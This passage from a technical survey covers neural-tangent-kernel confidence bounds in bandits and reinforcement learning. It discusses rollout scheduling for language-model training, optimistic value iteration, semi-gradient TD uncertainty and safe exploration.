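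The correction is not needed to remove bias under these assumptions. If arrival does not depend on the answer, a learner can leave out the missing preferences. This also reduces noise. In the example, the variance per round is 0.385 for the recorded value and 0.26 for the equivalent estimate from arrived preferences only. In the experiments, though, the corrected learner had lower regret than both a learner that ignored pending preferences and one that filled them in with its own predictions. The experiments used simulated rewards and 29 tasks of choosing among 500 prompts for a language model.

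### Scheduling data for language-model training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model answers each problem several times, and each scored answer is a rollout. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Rollout Bandits for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, use a bandit algorithm, CBS, to decide which rollouts to train on:

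1. A small network scores each rollout from ten numbers, such as its reward, its length, its age and how uncertain the model was about each word.
2. CBS repeatedly takes the rollout with the highest score or, with probability ε, the newest one.
3. After a training step, it measures how much the average reward on new problems rose, subtracts a penalty if the model's outputs became too random, and shares the result among the chosen rollouts.
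4. The scoring network takes a gradient step towards these values.

One version of CBS keeps the best 30% of the latest rollouts, and the other chooses from a buffer that also holds older ones. Lu and colleagues tested both with three training algorithms on Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained on 21,723 mathematics problems and averaged the scores on six benchmarks. Compared with training without CBS, the average score improved in 16 of 18 comparisons, with changes ranging from −1.7% to +15.7%. For the 8-billion model trained with GRPO, the 30% version raised the average score from 44.3 to 46.6. This version also halved the time spent updating the model. On the 4-billion model, random selection did worse than CBS with all three algorithms. For every run, they kept the checkpoint with the best score on the same benchmarks, which inflates all the scores.

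The NTK appears only in the regret proof. CBS explores at random and never computes a posterior variance. The theorem gives a regret of order √T(d̃ + S√d̃), where d̃ is the effective dimension and S again measures the rewards' kernel norm, but its conditions differ from the experiments:

- It covers one rollout per step, whereas the experiments selected about 300 or 1,000.
- It needs ε to fall to zero. With GRPO and one other algorithm, ε never fell below 0.2, so random choices alone can cost an amount proportional to T.
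- It needs a width of order T¹⁰, or about 10²⁷ for the 500 training steps of the GRPO runs.

The measured gains are therefore evidence for the scheduler but not for the NTK analysis. The regret also compares each choice with the best one for the current model, so it ignores that a rollout chosen now may make later training steps more or less productive. Such effects are the subject of reinforcement learning proper.

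### Optimism over many steps

In reinforcement learning, an action also determines the state the learner faces next. Let x now be a state-action pair, and let Q(x) be the expected total reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose each episode has a fixed number of steps.

Optimistic value iteration extends the UCB rule by working backwards from the last step. At the last step, it fits the rewards by kernel regression and adds β σ(x), exactly as in a bandit. At each earlier step, it fits the target

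reward + V(next state),

where V is the highest optimistic value among the actions available in that state. It adds β σ(x) again, caps the result at the largest possible total reward, and continues one step earlier. In the next episode the learner always takes the action with the highest optimistic value. If all the intervals hold, its expected loss in an episode is at most 2β times the expected sum of σ along its path. A neural version replaces the regression with a trained network and takes σ from the network's gradients.

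The function behind these targets is the Bellman backup of V, which is the expected reward at x plus the expected value of V at the next state. A bandit guarantee assumes that one function, f, has kernel norm at most B. V includes the bonuses from later steps, a maximum over actions and a cap, and it changes with the data, so a guarantee here needs a norm bound on the backup of every V the algorithm could construct.

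Random transitions can provide this. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling Complexity of TD and PPO in RKHS*, assume that the reward and the probability density of each next state, as functions of x, have kernel norm at most R. The backup averages these densities with weights V, so its norm is at most R plus R times the integral of |V|. The backup is therefore smooth even when V is very rough.

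With deterministic transitions, the backup is the reward plus V at a single next state, with no averaging. It therefore inherits the kinks in V, which occur wherever the best action changes. A function with such a kink has infinite norm under the ReLU NTK when x has three or more features, so the condition can fail even in a simple game with known rules and smooth rewards.

The multiplier also grows. With ten steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the targets range up to 10, so random transitions can make them about ten times as noisy as a single reward. V also depends on earlier transitions, so the proof has to cover all possible functions V at once, which adds a measure of how many there are to the multiplier.

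Zou and colleagues avoid exploration and estimate the value of a fixed policy from independent samples. For the NTK of a two-layer network on the sphere in d dimensions, they prove that the average error falls like n^(−(d+1)/(4d)). At d = 20, halving the error takes about 14 times as much data. An optimistic learner needs a bound on the error at each input, not on the average error.

### When training uses its own predictions

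Most deep reinforcement learning uses semi-gradient temporal-difference (TD) learning in place of exact value iteration. After a transition from x_i to x_i′ with reward r_i, the update moves Q(x_i) towards r_i + γQ(x_i′) and treats this target as a constant. (Here γ, without a subscript, is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count less, and is unrelated to γ_T.)

In the kernel regime, and if training converges, the result is

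Q_∞(x) = Q_0(x) + k(x)ᵀ(K_n − γK_n′)⁻¹(r − u_0 + γu_0′),

where K_n′ contains the kernel values between next inputs and observed inputs, r is the vector of rewards, and u_0 and u_0′ are the initial outputs at the observed and next inputs. In ordinary regression, the trained network weights the data exactly as the Gaussian process does, and the methods for repairing ensembles rely on this. A Gaussian process that observes r_i = Q(x_i) − γQ(x_i′) would use different weights from those above, because it also takes the covariances of Q(x_i′) into account. The two would agree if training differentiated the target as well.

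TD learning and the NTK-GP can give different predictions even from a single deterministic, noise-free transition. If x and x′ are 60 degrees apart, γ = 0.9, the reward is 1 and the initial function is zero, TD learning predicts 1.74 at x and 0.82 at x′, while the NTK-GP predicts 0.60 and −0.45. Both pairs satisfy Q(x) − 0.9Q(x′) = 1.

| Input | NTK-GP posterior variance | Variance of an ordinary ensemble | Variance if the initial functions have the NTK as covariance |
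|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1.31 | 1.58 | 3.80 |
| x′ | 1.62 | 1.95 | 4.69 |
| Opposite x | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

In ordinary regression, an ensemble's variance never exceeds the NTK posterior variance. Here it exceeds the posterior variance at x and falls below it at the opposite point, so rescaling by a constant cannot make them match. Starting from functions with the full NTK as covariance corrects the ensemble's variance in regression, but here it makes the variance at x almost three times too large.

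The posterior variance also gives the wrong error bar for the TD prediction. If Q has kernel norm at most B, the Cauchy–Schwarz argument for noise-free data still applies, but with the TD learning weights. It bounds the error at x by √3.80 B ≈ 1.95B, and some function with norm at most B attains this bound. An interval of B posterior standard deviations would have a half-width of only 1.14B.

Wu, van der Vaart and colleagues (2026), in *An NTK Theory Approach to UCB Estimation in Semi-gradient TD Learning*, prove that the variance of networks trained by semi-gradient TD learning cannot be reconciled with the posterior variance. They extend NTK theory to this kind of training with a penalty, derive an upper confidence bound on the value function directly, and show that a neural network can estimate this bound. The learner can then explore optimistically without a posterior variance.

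The result applies to wide networks in the kernel regime, so the problems of width and feature learning from the earlier sections apply here too. TD learning must also converge, which is not guaranteed when the data come from a policy other than the one being evaluated. As in bandits, a valid bound also needs an assumption such as a bounded kernel norm.

*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) replaces an ensemble with the prediction errors of a single network trained by TD learning. At infinite width, these errors match an ensemble's variance, which, by Wu and colleagues' result, is not the posterior variance.

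Freezing the targets during each phase of training makes that phase an ordinary regression again. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, prove that the infinite-width kernel then stays constant even though the batches of data change. The posterior variance measures the error relative to the frozen target, but not the error in the target itself. If each regression is off by at most e everywhere, repeated phases can lead to an error of e/(1 − γ), or 10e for γ = 0.9. St-Arnaud and colleagues' learner explores by searching for states and actions with a high predicted TD error, without using the posterior variance. It needed less data than standard deep Q-learning in a deterministic grid world.

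### When a wrong interval is dangerous

In some problems a bad action does damage that later rewards cannot make up for, such as a drug dose that harms a patient. Safe exploration adds a constraint c(x) ≥ 0, where c is unknown and the learner observes it with noise. It fits a second Gaussian process to c and allows an action only if the lower confidence bound is high enough:

μ_c(x) − β_t σ_c(x) ≥ 0.

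The learner starts from a few actions known to be safe. Among the allowed actions, it chooses those that may have high rewards or may show that neighbouring actions are safe too. If the intervals for c hold at every input in every round with probability 1 − δ, then with the same probability the learner never violates the constraint.

The multiplier β_t matters more in safe exploration than in regret minimisation, because a value that is too small lets the learner take unsafe actions. In regret minimisation, an ordinary UCB learner with too small a β_t at worst loses reward, and small multipliers did better than the theoretical one in the tests by Wenger and colleagues.

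Suppose c has norm at most 1 under the one-hidden-layer ReLU kernel, and the learner has observed c(x′) = 1 without noise. The valid multiplier, 1, allows inputs within 28 degrees of x′. A multiplier of 0.5 extends this to 51 degrees, and 0.01 extends it to 110 degrees. At 60 degrees the predicted value is 0.47, but the true value can be as low as −0.41. As with B in a bandit, the learner may not be able to tell from past data that its guess for the norm was too low.

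A valid guarantee exists for exact NTK regression, since the argument works for any kernel. It also holds for fixed gradient features of a finite network if c has a bounded norm under the empirical kernel. The noisy, adaptive case needs the multiplier with the maximum information gain, which came to 90 in the earlier example with ten features and 10,000 rounds. With intervals that wide, the learner could rarely show that a new action is safe, so it would stay close to where it started.

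In principle, the confidence theorem behind NeuralUCB would carry over to c for a trained network, but only at the enormous network widths computed earlier. At practical widths, its correction terms make the interval so wide that it would rule out every action. None of the confidence theorems discussed here gives an interval that is both valid and useful for safe exploration with a trained network of ordinary size.
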